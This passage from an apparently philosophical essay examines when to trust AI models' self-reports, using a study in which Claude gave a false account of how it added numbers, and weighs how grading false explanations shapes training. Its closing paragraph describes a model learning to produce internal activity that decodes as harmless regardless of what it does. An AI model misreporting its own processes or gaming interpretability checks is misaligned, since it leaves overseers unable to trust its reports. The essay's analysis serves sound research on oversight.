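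*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends an externalist account of when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output, against the common assumption that they must survey its inner workings. On this account, a user can reasonably believe that 36 and 59 make 95 because the model is reliable at adding small numbers. The model's false explanation gives her no reason to doubt the sum, but it does give her a reason not to use the model's explanations to check harder calculations.

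### Treating self-reports consistently

Distrust of models' explanations could turn into a habit of dismissing everything they say about themselves. Petruzella (2025) criticizes this habit in *The Inconsistency Critique*. People argue with chatbots about history, accept their corrections and cite their answers, but when a chatbot says it finds a problem interesting, the same people reply that it is "just saying that". Petruzella objects that people reject such reports because they come from a chatbot, without examining the particular report, but does not claim that the reports are true.

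In Petruzella's strongest example, people put it down to training when a model says it has feelings but tend to believe the model when it denies having them, even though training shapes both answers. The same point applies when a model describes how it did a sum. Learning to reply "I have no insight into my own processing" whenever anyone asks does not make that reply accurate, and for Claude Opus 4.1 it would sometimes have been false.

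Petruzella also considers the best reply, which is that models learn about history from texts about history but learn to talk about inner states from texts about *human* inner states. The addition study illustrates this difference better than any example about feelings, because researchers could check the model's explanation against its internal activity. Petruzella answers that we trust models on factual matters mainly because we can verify their claims, and asks whether research on their internal activity could provide similar checks on what they say about themselves. It can for sums, and Claude's explanation failed the check, so our distrust of that explanation rests on evidence rather than prejudice against machines.

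That distrust should go no further than the evidence supports. A false account of a sum is a poor reason to ignore a model's report that a file is missing, and it is little evidence about feelings, which are Petruzella's main concern. Nobody yet knows which activity, if any, would make a report of a feeling true, so nobody knows how to check one by tracing activity. Until someone does, a grader could say whether the report was cautious enough for the evidence available, but not whether it was primarily correct.

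### What excuses would teach a model

Excusing a person's false explanation usually has little effect on how she explains herself later, but excusing a model's can have a much larger effect, because developers use grades in training. Suppose a model explains 100 of its calculations and earns one point for each of the ten true explanations. If the grader excuses the 90 false ones by giving them zero, the model scores 10. If the grader deducts three points for each false one, as under the scoring rule with a 75% threshold, the model scores 10 − 270, or −260. Since refusing to explain anything scores zero, training teaches the model to keep telling people that it carried the 1 under the first rule and to decline to explain under the second.

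Silence would also do harm, since some self-reports are useful. A user needs to know about a missing file, and a developer would want to know about a strange disturbance that the model had really noticed. Anthropic's experiments with planted concepts suggest that later training affects both failures to report and false reports. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, but some of those versions also claimed to notice planted concepts when there were none.

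Giving full marks for hedged answers would not solve the problem on its own, because a model could attach "I can't tell whether this is what happened" to every report about itself, even one about a file it had plainly failed to open. The grader would have to reward the hedge only where the model had no better information, which depends on the kind of self-report. A model can check a claim about the transcript, so it should look and then say what it found. Most models can't do better than a hedged answer when they report how they added two numbers.

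It also helps to separate the excuse from the correction, as Kelp and Simion do for the Uno player. A grader can mark "I carried the 1" as false and supply a better answer while accepting that the model could not have known. The excuse would then affect what we conclude about the model, such as whether it is careless or dishonest, but the sentence would still need correcting.

Corrections of this kind require knowing what the model actually did, and so far researchers have traced only a small number of tasks. Using the new tools to automate this is risky. Dubach worries that if developers reward a model for internal activity that looks harmless when decoded, it will learn to produce activity that decodes as harmless, whatever it is actually doing. Similarly, a model rewarded for explanations that match the decoded description of its activity might learn to explain itself more accurately,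 or its activity might change so that the decoder's output describes the textbook method. To tell which had happened, developers would need a second way of tracing the sum that they had never used in training.
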